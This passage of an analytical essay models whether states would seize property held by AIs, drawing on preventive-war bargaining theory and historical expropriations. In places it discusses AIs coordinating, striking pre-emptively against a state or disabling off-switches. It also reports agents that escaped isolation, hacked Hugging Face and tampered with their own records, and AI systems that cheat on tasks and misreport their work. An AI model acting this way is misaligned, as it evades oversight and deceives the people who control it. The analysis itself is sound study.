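With δ at 0.95, this is more than 10.88 only if recovery takes at least 17 years. If the AI takes all of the bargaining surplus, the deal is worth only 7.08 and the 10.4 falls to 6.4. Seizure is then better for the state than the deal if recovery takes at least six years.

The state could also seize the property again each time the AI recovered, or shut the AI down. The table below is based on the assumptions that recovery takes seven years, that every seizure carries the same risk and removes a fifth of the benefits until the AI recovers, and that a shutdown is permanent but removes two fifths of the benefits.

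| What the state does | Value if the state keeps the bargaining surplus | Value if the AI takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a deal | 10.88 | 7.08 |
| Seizes once, and the AI never recovers | 12.80 | 12.80 |
| Seizes once, and the AI recovers after seven years | 9.67 | 7.44 |
| Seizes every seven years | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Shuts the AI down | 9.60 | 9.60 |

If the state can expect to keep the surplus, only a permanent seizure is better than a deal, but if the AI would take the surplus, every option in the table is better. The objection that seizure settles nothing is therefore strong when the state could get good terms from the AI and much weaker when it could not.

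Repeated seizure does badly because each attempt carries a one in five chance of losing everything. If every later seizure were sure to succeed, the policy would be worth 12.8 again. That assumption seems optimistic, since an AI that has lost its property once will expect a second attempt.

A regular levy would be less dramatic, but to keep a company that doubles every year at a constant size, the state would have to take half of it every year. Powell's point about the burden of permanent deterrence also applies. If the state has to monitor AI owners and take their property indefinitely, it may come to see shutting them down as less burdensome.

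Shutting down an AI prevents it from recovering. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as human attacks on an AI. They argue that each side has good reason to make its attack permanent, because an opponent disabled only temporarily can regroup and strike back. By that reasoning, confiscating an AI's money and leaving it running is about the worst option, because it makes the AI an enemy without disabling it.

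On the other hand, shutdown also ends everything the AI would have produced. In the example, shutdown is better than the more generous deal only if it destroys less than 32 percent of the total value. It also deals with only one AI. The developer can train another, and if the law still allows AIs to own property, the ministry will face the same decision again.

### Who are the two sides?

So far the argument has treated "the state" and "the AI" as two players, each with a single will. Goldstein does this openly, comparing the power of the two sides and setting aside the motives of particular leaders and interest groups. Goldstein intends the analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union, company or government of different AIs, on the grounds that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players.

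Goldstein describes how separate AIs might act together. They could vote online and pool money through digital banking. They might start with strikes, then jointly fund research and other things that benefit them all, and later set up police forces to protect themselves and taxes to pay for them. Very large AI corporations that looked after the interests of AIs could play a similar role. Goldstein adds that a war would not require an AI government, since most wars today are civil wars and loosely organised groups can fight them.

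*The case for AI property rights* is more sceptical, because private information and commitment problems would hinder agreements among AIs too, however rational they were. It notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, which casts doubt on the idea that AIs could overcome these problems by showing each other their source code. Copies of one system may be an exception. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to reproduce partly because an AI that coordinated easily with many copies of itself might have little reason left to keep the peace.

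If AIs do not act together, the freight company's growth is not growth in the power of "AI". The company is one large business among many, with AI competitors willing to take its customers, and the state has much less to fear from it. But nobody could make a promise on behalf of all AIs either, so the state cannot get a general settlement even if it wants one.

Disunity among AIs would make seizure easier as well. Goldstein borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him, but it will fail if its members cannot coordinate. A government could use the same weakness to take AI-owned companies one at a time. Announcing that it would take them all would give AIs with nothing else in common a reason to cooperate.

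The state is not a single player either. In a model by Powell, a government starts a war that is bad for its country because winning helps the ruling faction stay in office. The model can be adapted to expropriation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state and an AI are in a dispute over assets worth 100, and that a seizure has a 0.9 chance of success and destroys a fifth of the value either way. The state can expect 72 from a seizure and the AI 8. The AI would give up as much as 92 to avoid it, so a settlement would be much better for the country.

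Now suppose two parties compete for office, and whichever one governs controls four fifths of what the state has and must leave the rest to its rival. The governing party has a 40 percent chance of staying in power if it settles and an 80 percent chance after a successful seizure. It can therefore expect 44 percent of the state's 92, or about 40, if it settles, and 68 percent of 72, or about 49, if it seizes. So it seizes the assets, and would do so whenever success raised its chance of staying in power above about 60 percent.

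This could happen even if the AI were not growing. The shift in power is between political parties, and the governing party would still want to seize the AI's property if it were guaranteed that the AI would always be weak. The seizure would therefore fail the test that separates preventive expropriation from other kinds, even if ministers cited future dangers. Goldstein raises a similar possibility, that leaders might attack AIs to distract voters who had lost their jobs to AI, and mentions the view that Argentina's rulers went to war over the Falklands in 1982 for a similar reason.

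Party politics can also prevent a seizure that would benefit the state as a whole. If the freight company's employees live in the districts that decide elections, the governing party may leave it alone for longer than a purely strategic state would.

### How AIs might respond to an expected seizure

In the standard model, the rising party waits. The AI in the worked example can expect 3.2 from a conflict today, no matter who starts it. If it reaches next year in peace, it can secure 9.6, which is worth 9.12 today. It therefore loses nothing by waiting, even if the state is almost certainly about to act.

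This changes if there is an advantage in moving first. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 if it acts first and 0.1 if the state does. Acting first is then worth 4.8 to the AI, and having the state seize its property first is worth 1.6. The AI still does better to wait unless it puts the chance of seizure above about 57 percent. Goldstein notes that in wars, too, the rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

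The expectation of a seizure can be dangerous even if the state never carries one out. Salib and Goldstein describe relations between humans and AIs with private law rights as a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. They think granting these rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. A parliamentary debate about confiscating AI-held property would signal the opposite. *Consider granting AIs freedom* warns that AIs without legal rights may act pre-emptively to secure their own existence. An AI that expects to lose its property rights soon has a similar reason to do so.

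Monteiro and Debs describe a different reason for a rising party to fight. In the standard model the amount to be divided is fixed, so peace wastes nothing. In theirs, the weaker party has to invest to produce anything, and the stronger party can take more of the result even after the two have agreed on a division. The weaker party foresees this and invests too little. War becomes possible when the value lost to underinvestment exceeds the cost of fighting, because the winner can invest freely from then on.

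A simple example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose an investment of I produces 2√I and costs I. The best choice is to invest 1, for a gain of 1. In the two-period version of the model, a party with a 0.2 chance of winning a war can count on keeping a fifth of what it produces, so it invests 0.04 and the total gain falls to 0.36. With a 0.6 chance of winning, it would invest 0.36 and the total gain would be 0.84. If δ is 0.95, war breaks out when its combined cost to the two sides is less than about 0.31 per period if the party's chance of winning is 0.2, and less than about 0.08 if it is 0.6.

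Weakness therefore makes war more likely in this model. A weak party has poor prospects in a war, but peace is also worth little to it because it cannot use the threat of war to get better terms. Monteiro and Debs show that such a party may fight even if it expects to grow stronger.

Monteiro and Debs apply the model to Japan in 1941. Japan's economy had grown from 15 percent of the American economy in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, but it depended on imported oil, much of it from the United States. In July 1941, the day after Japan began its advance into South-East Asia, the United States stopped all oil sales to it. Less than five months later, Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was more than four times as large. Monteiro and Debs present economic motives as one cause among several, and other scholars put more weight on Japanese overconfidence.

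The model is about great powers, but Monteiro and Debs say it can apply to any two parties, including ones within a state, if one controls resources the other needs to grow. A government would be in that position if it decided how much electricity and computing power an AI could buy, or if it took half of the freight company every year. The government might regard the levy as a mild alternative to seizure, but the AI might see no point in investing and weigh a stagnant peace against its chances in a conflict.

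An AI's chances of winning might be very poor. In the model, a victorious challenger gains free use of its resources, but an AI whose servers are in the state's territory could lose everything in the first hour. The model therefore identifies a possible reason for an AI to fight, but does not show that this reason would usually be sufficient.

Monteiro and Debs find that war is less likely when institutions limit what the stronger party can take. For an AI owner, such institutions could be constitutional limits on confiscation and special taxes, enforced by courts the government obeys. These limits would give the AI a better reason to invest and keep the peace, but would also stop the finance ministry from acting before the company outgrew it.

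## How large and how fast the shift would have to be

The finance ministry's decision depends on how fast the balance of power is changing, which can't be read directly from the yearly doubling of the freight company's revenue. The bargaining models give a threshold for that change, which is higher when a seizure would destroy more. They differ on whether a slow shift can cross it.

### The threshold and the cost of a seizure

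For very patient parties, Powell's condition can be rewritten as Δ > d/(1 − d). If the AI's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d), nothing it can credibly offer will satisfy the state.

| Cost of conflict (d) | Threshold for the jump, d/(1 − d) | If the AI's chance of winning is 0.2 now, it would have to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.253 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No possible value |

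If d is 0.05, a jump of just over five percentage points is enough to motivate preventive expropriation, and that is probably smaller than the error in the forecast officials would rely on. If d is 0.5, even an AI about to become invincible could offer the state enough to dissuade it from expropriating.

There are no AI-owned businesses from which to estimate d. In a seizure, d would include the output lost because the state ran the business worse than the AI did, the services customers went without, and any damage the AI did in retaliation. It would also include investments other AI owners gave up because they expected their property to be seized next.

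How long a loss lasts matters more than how dramatic it is. In the earlier worked example, if each period is a year, a retaliatory strike that wiped out every benefit for a month would destroy about 0.4 percent of the total value, while a permanent one-fifth drop in the company's productivity would destroy 20 percent.

The size of d therefore depends largely on whether the state can replace the AI. If the state seizes the lorries and contracts and can hire a comparable system to schedule them, d might be close to 0.05. If most of the company's value came from the AI's skill and nobody else can supply that skill, d might be nearer 0.5. So an AI that is easy to replace is the easiest to expropriate, but it is also the least likely to become a threat.

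### When power changes only through concessions

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that divide territory, where holding more territory improves a state's odds in a later war. In each period, one state announces a new division. The other either accepts it or fights, at odds that still depend on the old division. Accepting keeps the peace for that period but leaves that state weaker in the next.

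Fearon proved that the weaker state never chooses to fight rather than begin making concessions, provided that the odds of winning a war change smoothly with territory, the territory is divisible and neither state likes gambling. Under these conditions, the stronger state can always find a demand small enough for the weaker one to accept. It prefers making that demand to fighting, because it can keep what a war would have destroyed.

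The demands can be very small. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, a war would cost the other side 4, and δ is 0.95. The first state can then take 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 of the territory in each period. If the territory had no effect on military strength, the state could demand 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 more than its odds in a war would justify. The other side concedes much less when it expects further demands, but it would still give up 1% of the territory in each period rather than fight.

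After fifty such demands, a state that held half the territory has none. Fearon's result therefore rules out war but does not protect the weaker side, which may choose to disappear rather than fight a war it would almost certainly lose. Whether the process stops earlier depends on how much the odds of winning a war change with territory. If they change half as much as in this example and a war costs 1, the division settles at 60 to 40. If they change more than one for one, the side that starts out well behind loses nearly everything.

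War becomes possible again when a small concession, such as a river crossing or a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of winning. In Fearon's version, where the cost of war is fixed, any abrupt change can be enough if the parties are patient and one of them is dissatisfied with what it has. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the abrupt change has to be at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before.

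For AIs, the equivalent of territory would be whatever the state lets them own or do. Computing power is easy to hand over in small amounts, since people already rent it by the hour. Goldstein thinks no obvious compromise is possible over an AI's right to improve itself, because even a limited right would cause a limited shift in power. But the parties in Fearon's model successfully bargain over limited shifts. It would be harder to bargain over a concession whose effect nobody can keep small, such as letting an AI disable its off-switch.

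### When power grows by itself

In Fearon's 1996 model, the balance of power stays the same unless someone concedes something. Colin Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), modeled power that keeps shifting over many periods and showed that slow but persistent growth can cause preventive war even if no single shift is large.

A gradual shift can still give the state reason to expropriate, even if no single year's rise comes near the threshold of 0.25. In the earlier example, the AI's chance of winning would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 in one year, and conflict would destroy a fifth of the benefits. Suppose the same rise takes four years, at 0.1 a year. The most the AI can offer is to hand over all the benefits for those four years, after which it could expect to get 9.6 by force. That offer is worth 20 − 0.95⁴ × 9.6 = 12.18 to the state today, less than the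 12.8 it can expect from acting now.

In general, peace breaks down if there is some future year n for which

δⁿpₙ − p₀ > d/(1 − d),

where p₀ is the AI's chance of winning now and pₙ is its chance in year n. Powell's condition is the case where n is 1. The discounting makes slow growth safer, but only gradually. If the rise from 0.2 to 0.6 takes six years, the AI's best promise is worth 12.94 and peace can hold. If the parties are more patient, with δ at 0.98, the rise has to take at least 15 years. And if δ is 0.95 but conflict destroys only a twentieth of the benefits, it has to take at least 19.

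The speed of the shift has to be judged against how heavily the parties discount the future. Measuring the shift in months instead of years would make each step smaller but would not make the situation safer.

Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 result as a reason to think that sudden gains in AI ability are more dangerous than continuous ones. They may well be, but the result doesn't establish this, because it concerns power that changes smoothly with each concession. An AI's abilities may improve smoothly over time without the state conceding anything, and Krainin's result is the better guide to that case. Goldstein also argues, drawing on the political scientist Jack Levy, that a fast shift is dangerous because it leaves the declining side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation.

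AI-held wealth falls somewhere between the two models. The state decides whether AIs may own ports, how much computing power they may buy and what tax they pay, so it could extend these permissions in small steps and stop when it liked, much as with the territory in Fearon's model. But once the freight company has permission to operate, its profits compound without any further decision by the state, and AI systems in general become more capable whether or not any of them owns property. A state that could reliably withhold the next permission would have little reason to seize what it had already allowed. If most of the shift comes from growing capability, however, neither withholding permission nor seizing the company would stop it.

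### How fast AI is changing

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

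Software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability about every four and a half months, a more than sixfold gain each year. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled roughly every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI systems would be completing projects that take an expert several months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues treat this extrapolation as tentative and note that current systems still cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some things that experienced researchers can do.

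By any of these measures, AI is improving much faster than states usually gain on one another. None of them measures AI-held wealth, which is still zero. Anthropic, for example, owns the results when an AI does a quarter of its research.

Faster progress might not make AIs that own property richer. The price of running an AI system at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Suppose the freight AI earns its profits by scheduling lorries better than anyone else. A year later, a newer system may do the job equally well for a ninth of the cost or less. Unless the freight AI can upgrade itself or has moved its savings into things that keep their value, such as land, progress in AI threatens its fortune. AIs as a group could become much more productive while most of the gain went to their customers.

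These figures also don't measure how AIs would fare in a conflict with a state. Governments can use AI too, and if the police and the tax office improve as fast as the freight company does, the company's chance of resisting them may hardly change. Evidence of what AI systems do without anyone intending it is more relevant. In 2026, OpenAI set about 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, and they were meant to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. Breaking into one company is much easier than resisting a state, but the agents did it without owning any property, so expropriation would have taken nothing from them.

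### The dispute over self-accelerating progress

The shift would be fastest if AI research sped itself up, with better AI systems doing more of the research that produces their successors. Progress could then accelerate even without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

In Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of AIs improving AI software, the pace of progress depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AIs do all the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

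Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI research. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and in two of the fields the plausible range extends well below 1. These figures may be too high for predicting an explosion, they argue, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and only the number of researchers would grow quickly in an explosion. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input. Allowing for this in a simple model cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all the central estimates below 1.

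*The case for AI property rights* gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 to 10 percent chance for similar reasons. It gives r in recent AI research about an even chance of being above 1. But past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. In an explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate their own data, which works for chess but not for geography. According to the essay, the most reliable data, from a chess program with a detailed record of its changes, gives the lowest estimate of r.

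Chan and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. They calculate that if r stayed at its central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed, because it is unclear whether researchers will need ever larger experiments or can learn enough from small ones. They also note that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a system's initial training, which would raise the true figure.

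The disagreement is therefore mostly about experiments, and nobody has good data on them. The jump at Anthropic from 1 to 26 percent suggests that full automation may be closer than it seemed, but it does not settle the disagreement, because r concerns what would happen after full automation.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) accounts for the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor, which most of these models leave out. In the usual equations, growth that stays sufficiently faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time between systems shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise progress can still accelerate enormously, but it remains finite at every date. Training runs can now take three months or more, so this limit may matter soon.

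A limit of this kind would do little to reassure a finance ministry. Powell's condition is met by a single large enough jump in the AI's chance of winning, which can happen without growth heading towards infinity. Even if new systems arrive at fixed intervals, the jumps get bigger if each system improves on its predecessor by more than the previous one did. Ord himself warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from AIs of intermediate power.

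An intelligence explosion would be the clearest case of a large and rapid shift, but AI-held property would matter least there, because the shift would come from what AIs could do, whatever they owned. A company that doubles every year would not even double in the months that an explosion might take. Wealth has time to become important only if progress is slower. *The case for AI property rights* presents slower progress as a good thing because AIs would then have time to become part of the existing property system and come to depend on it. But Krainin's result implies that several years of steady growth in AIs' power could still be enough to provoke a seizure.

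### When the state comes to depend on AI

The ministry might also lose its ability to seize anything even if AI never advances suddenly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose their influence gradually, with no attack and no obvious moment to object. Chan and colleagues are also concerned that automating government work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to take or consolidate power.

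If AI systems run the tax office and the land registry, officials may not be able to seize the freight company when those systems oppose the seizure. And if food reaches the shops only because the company's software works, seizing the company could do far more damage than it would today.

*The case for AI property rights* gives a more hopeful account of a similar process. It compares AIs and humans to Amazon and a beach ice cream seller. Amazon is vastly better organised, yet it leaves the seller's property alone because both belong to the same legal and economic system. The comparison is strongest if AIs and humans depend on each other. If a state needs AI-run freight but the AI needs nothing that the state or its citizens can provide, the state is in a much weaker position than the ice cream seller, who can use the same courts as Amazon.

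Expected dependence on an AI's services can make an early seizure either less or more attractive. In the original worked example, conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits whenever it occurs, and seizing now is worth 12.8 to the state. Suppose that by next year a conflict would destroy two fifths, because both sides had come to rely on the services. The AI could then gain less by force, so if the state keeps the bargaining surplus, accommodation is worth up to 13.16 instead of 10.88, which is enough to prevent a seizure. If the AI takes the surplus, the state gets only what it could get by fighting. Accommodation is then worth 5.56 instead of 7.08, which gives the state more reason to seize this year, even though the same dependence would deter a seizure next year.

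How fast the cost of conflict rises also affects when the state should act. Suppose the state has decided to seize the company eventually, the odds are not changing, and the AI hands over all the benefits in the meantime. The state then does better to wait if the cost of conflict stays at 0.2, but to act at once if the cost rises by more than about 2.4 percentage points a year. Waiting until the last safe moment is also hard, because dependence builds up through thousands of separate purchases and officials may not notice when a seizure stops being practical.

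The motive for preventive expropriation fades once a conflict would do too much damage for seizure to be worthwhile. Officials are therefore most tempted early on, when the company is still easy to replace but they expect that it soon won't be. At that stage they also know least about whether it will ever become a threat.

A government could reduce its dependence on AI owners without seizing anything, for instance by keeping human dispatchers employed and buying from several competing AI companies. This would strengthen its position in any later bargaining. It would also make a seizure less disruptive and so lower the threshold for one. AI owners would therefore have reason to want the state to depend on them, but the government would see any attempt to increase that dependence as proof that it should act soon.

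## What past seizures of rising economic actors show

No government has yet had to decide whether to seize an AI's property, but many have faced owners who were becoming richer and harder to control, and some seized those owners' property. The question is whether they did so because they feared how powerful the owners would become or because they wanted the property.

### A test for a preventive motive

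A ruler who fears a rich owner usually wants the owner's money too, so the two motives for a seizure are hard to separate. A preventive motive is more plausible if the owner was growing stronger at the time, since otherwise there was no power shift to prevent, and if the rulers said or wrote that they feared this growth. Private remarks made before a seizure are better evidence than public statements made afterwards, because rulers who wanted the money may publicly cite danger as a more respectable reason.

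The value of the assets may be enough to explain a seizure. If the same government also took property from owners who could never have threatened it, fear adds little to the explanation. Attempts to bargain can also help reveal the motive. A predatory government should accept an offer worth more than the seizure, while one acting preventively may turn down even a generous offer.

The table applies these questions to four owners, one of which faced two different states. Several of the answers are open to dispute.

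| Case | Was the owner growing stronger? | Did rulers express fear of its growth? | Would the assets alone explain the outcome? | Did anyone try a bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights Templar, France, 1307 | No | No, they alleged heresy | Largely | Only over reform of the order |
| Yukos, Russia, from 2003 | Yes | Witnesses said so, but Russia denied it | Partly | Yes |
| Ant Group and Alibaba, China, from 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
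| East India Company, Bengal, 1756 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| East India Company, Britain, 1767–1858 | Yes, for most of the period | Yes | Partly | Yes, repeatedly |

### The Knights Templar

The Templars were a Catholic military order that protected pilgrims and fought in the Crusades. At their peak they had 15,000 to 20,000 members, about a tenth of them knights, and they owned estates and lent money across Europe. They answered directly to the pope, so kings had little authority over them.

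On 13 October 1307 officers of Philip IV of France arrested Templars throughout the kingdom. In November Pope Clement V, under pressure from Philip, told other Christian rulers to do the same and to hold the order's property for the Church. Clement dissolved the order in 1312, and two years later Philip's officers burned its last grand master, Jacques de Molay.

Philip IV of France's seizure of Templar property is a doubtful example of preventive expropriation, because the Templars were in decline. They were still rich, armed and outside the king's control, but the crusaders had lost Acre, their last major stronghold in the Holy Land, in 1291, and the Templars had lost their island base at Ruad in 1302. Philip was also heavily in debt. In 1306 he had expelled the Jews from France and taken their property, although they had no army and no prospect of one. Historians generally think his finances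 were a large part of the reason he moved against the Templars, and some put more weight on his religious convictions or his struggle with the papacy.

Clement had tried to find a compromise by proposing to merge the Templars with the Hospitallers, another military order, but de Molay opposed the idea. In August 1307 Clement also agreed to hold an inquiry into the accusations against the Templars, but Philip made the arrests before it could begin.

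Clement assigned the estates to the Hospitallers instead of letting Philip keep them, and in 1313 the Hospitallers agreed to pay the French crown 200,000 livres to settle its claims. In Portugal, King Dinis moved the Templars' lands into a new order with closer ties to the crown. If Philip had mainly feared the Templars' independence, he might have tried something similar.

### Yukos

Yukos is much harder to classify. In 2002 it was Russia's largest oil company and one of the ten most valuable oil and gas companies in the world, according to IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was one of the oligarchs, businessmen who bought state assets cheaply in the 1990s and gained political influence. He funded opposition parties, and in April 2003 Yukos announced a merger with another large oil company, Sibneft.

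Police arrested Khodorkovsky on 25 October 2003, and he spent the next ten years in detention. The authorities charged Yukos about $33 billion in back taxes. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit for 260.75 billion roubles, then about $9.4 billion, to a newly created company that state-owned Rosneft soon bought. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft and Gazprom, another state company, acquired what remained.

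Yukos's former shareholders took Russia to arbitration, arguing that by early 2003 officials had come to see Khodorkovsky's political activity, together with the company's growing economic power, as a threat. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2014) records the evidence for this claim, most of which came from the shareholders' witnesses. Andrei Illarionov, formerly President Putin's chief economic adviser, testified that prosecutors had set up a unit of about 50 people in late 2002 to fabricate evidence against Khodorkovsky and Yukos. He would not name the official who had told him. Russia's lawyers objected that this was hearsay and described the whole affair as enforcement against a very large tax fraud. However, they called no fact witnesses to contradict Illarionov, and the tribunal found him credible.

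Jacques Kosciusko-Morizet, a Yukos director, described what looks like the offer of a bargain. He testified that in August 2003 he asked Khodorkovsky what the security services wanted. Khodorkovsky said they wanted him to sign a two-line confession to crimes. They would keep it and phone him from time to time to ask for a favour. Yukos's problems would disappear if he signed, but he refused.

A signed confession would have largely solved a commitment problem, because officials could have threatened to use it against the man who ran Yukos however rich the company became. If the account is accurate, they were willing to leave the company alone in return for a reliable guarantee of obedience, as one would expect if the motive was preventive. But the account is second-hand, and the favours could have included money. Russia's lawyers replied that the story was consistent with the authorities having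 valid grounds for criminal charges.

The later purchase of Sibneft also suggests that the state did not seize Yukos only for its oil. In 2005 the state gas company Gazprom bought control of Sibneft from Roman Abramovich and his partners for about $13 billion. The state wanted both companies, but it paid for Sibneft, whose owner had not challenged it.

Other evidence points to predation. In 2004 Yukos repeatedly offered shares to cover its tax debt and asked to pay in instalments. Officials refused, partly because others disputed its ownership of some of the shares. Once Rosneft owned Yukos's production unit, the tax claims against that unit fell. Mondaq's *Historic Award in the Yukos Majority Shareholders Arbitration* reports that the tribunal concluded Russia's main aim was to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets rather than to collect taxes.

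The tribunal also accepted that the authorities wanted to eliminate Khodorkovsky as a political opponent. That motive differs somewhat from fear of his future power, because he was already funding Putin's opponents. Illarionov testified that shortly after the arrest, Putin complained about Khodorkovsky's support for the Communist Party and his merger talks with an American oil company. Punishment would explain the first complaint, but the second fits prevention better, since taking Yukos would have been much harder once it had a large American shareholder.

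The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious. European Sources Online's *European court faults Russia over Yukos* reports that in 2011 the court found no misuse of legal proceedings to destroy Yukos. The court did find the tax trial unfair, partly because Yukos's lawyers had only four working days to study at least 43,000 pages of evidence. In *Case of Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013), it again declined to find that the authorities had acted for an improper purpose, but wrote that officials were trying to reduce the oligarchs' political influence and that the state was one of the main beneficiaries of Yukos's break-up. The shareholders attributed the difference to the court's standard of proof, which required direct and incontrovertible evidence of an improper motive.

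The arbitrators awarded the shareholders just over $50 billion, after a 25 percent deduction because Yukos had contributed to its own losses. Russia spent the next eleven years trying to overturn the award in the Dutch courts. DW's *Dutch top court sides with Moscow against Yukos shareholders* (2021) reported that in November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court quashed a ruling in the shareholders' favour and sent the case to Amsterdam for a new decision. The Amsterdam judges rejected Russia's last argument, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision on 17 October 2025. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion including interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

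The shareholders are still trying to collect the money. In March 2026 the High Court in London ruled that they could enforce the award in Britain (Kommersant, *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа*, 2026). Russia appealed, and the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because there was a real risk that it would refuse to pay if it lost (Law360, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In Finland, a related company, Yukos Capital, is one of three claimants seeking a total of more than €25 billion from Russia and Gazprom. There are too few Russian assets there to pay most of it (Kommersant, *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии*, 2026).

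The law has therefore given the shareholders a very large claim, but more than twenty years after the arrest they are still trying to collect it. They had this much protection only because they had invested through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which let them use an international treaty. An AI that owned property only under the law of the state that seized it could not use such a treaty.

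### Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group runs Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than a billion users. By mid-2020 it had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of outstanding loans and held only about 2 percent of them on its own balance sheet. It was preparing the largest share sale in history, which would have valued it at more than $300 billion.

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, who also controlled Ant, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position, and told Ant to restructure as a financial holding company under central bank supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than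 half to about 6 percent. Six months later regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, and a share buyback valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation.

The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo did express concern about growth in December 2020, when it called for measures against the "disorderly expansion of capital". But regulators also had an ordinary reason to intervene, because Ant collected fees on loans while banks carried nearly all the risk of default. Many observers saw the suspension as punishment because it came just after Ma's speech.

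Ma seems to have been willing to bargain. The Wall Street Journal reported that he told regulators on 2 November that the state could take any of Ant's platforms the country needed. The government could have accepted if it had simply wanted Ant's business. Instead, it limited what Ant could do and who could control it, and left most of the ownership in private hands.

Ma is still a wealthy shareholder. In August 2026 he and Alibaba's managers bought more than HK$800 million of the company's shares, according to Caixin's *马云、蔡崇信、吴泳铭增持阿里港股 能否扭转阿里股价颓势？* (2026). CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* reports that Ant's international business now plans its own Hong Kong listing.

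The government could safely leave them this wealth because it could still act again. *China investigates Meituan, Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it opened another antitrust investigation into an Alibaba unit in September 2026. A state that can still act again has no serious commitment problem, so the government did not need to expropriate, even if its motive was partly preventive.

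### The East India Company

The English East India Company, founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, is the closest parallel to an owner that becomes a power in its own right. Its army grew from about 3,000 regular soldiers in 1749 to 67,000 in 1778, and it eventually ruled much of India.

Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab of Bengal, tried to stop the East India Company early on. In 1756 he demanded that it stop strengthening its fort at Calcutta and objected to its traders' abuse of their exemption from customs duties. When the Company did not comply, he captured the town in June. Company forces from Madras retook it in January 1757 and defeated him at Plassey that June, with the help of Bengali bankers and one of his own commanders. By 1765 the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes.

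This may be the clearest example of a preventive motive among these cases, although Siraj ud-Daulah was also enforcing his own rules. The Company's growing military strength alarmed him, and he had tried to get it to stop the buildup before he attacked. But most of the Company was out of his reach. With ships, money and soldiers elsewhere, it retook the town in little more than six months. A state that seized an AI's local assets while copies of the AI ran on computers abroad could have the same problem.

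The British government proceeded much more slowly. In 1767 it got the East India Company to pay it £400,000 a year. When the Company ran short of cash in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million, restricted its dividends and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general for Bengal. A bill in 1783 would have transferred control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. Its opponents called this an attack on chartered property rights, and the House of Lords rejected it after George III intervened. The India Act of 1784 left the Company its trade and most of its appointments, but put its political decisions under a government board.

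In 1813 Parliament ended most of the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it ended the Company's commercial business. The Crown took over the Company's territories and army in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

British politicians had several motives. They wanted a share of Bengal's revenue, and the East India Company's misrule, including its conduct during the famine of 1770, had caused a scandal. They also worried about the Company's power at home, where men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats in Parliament.

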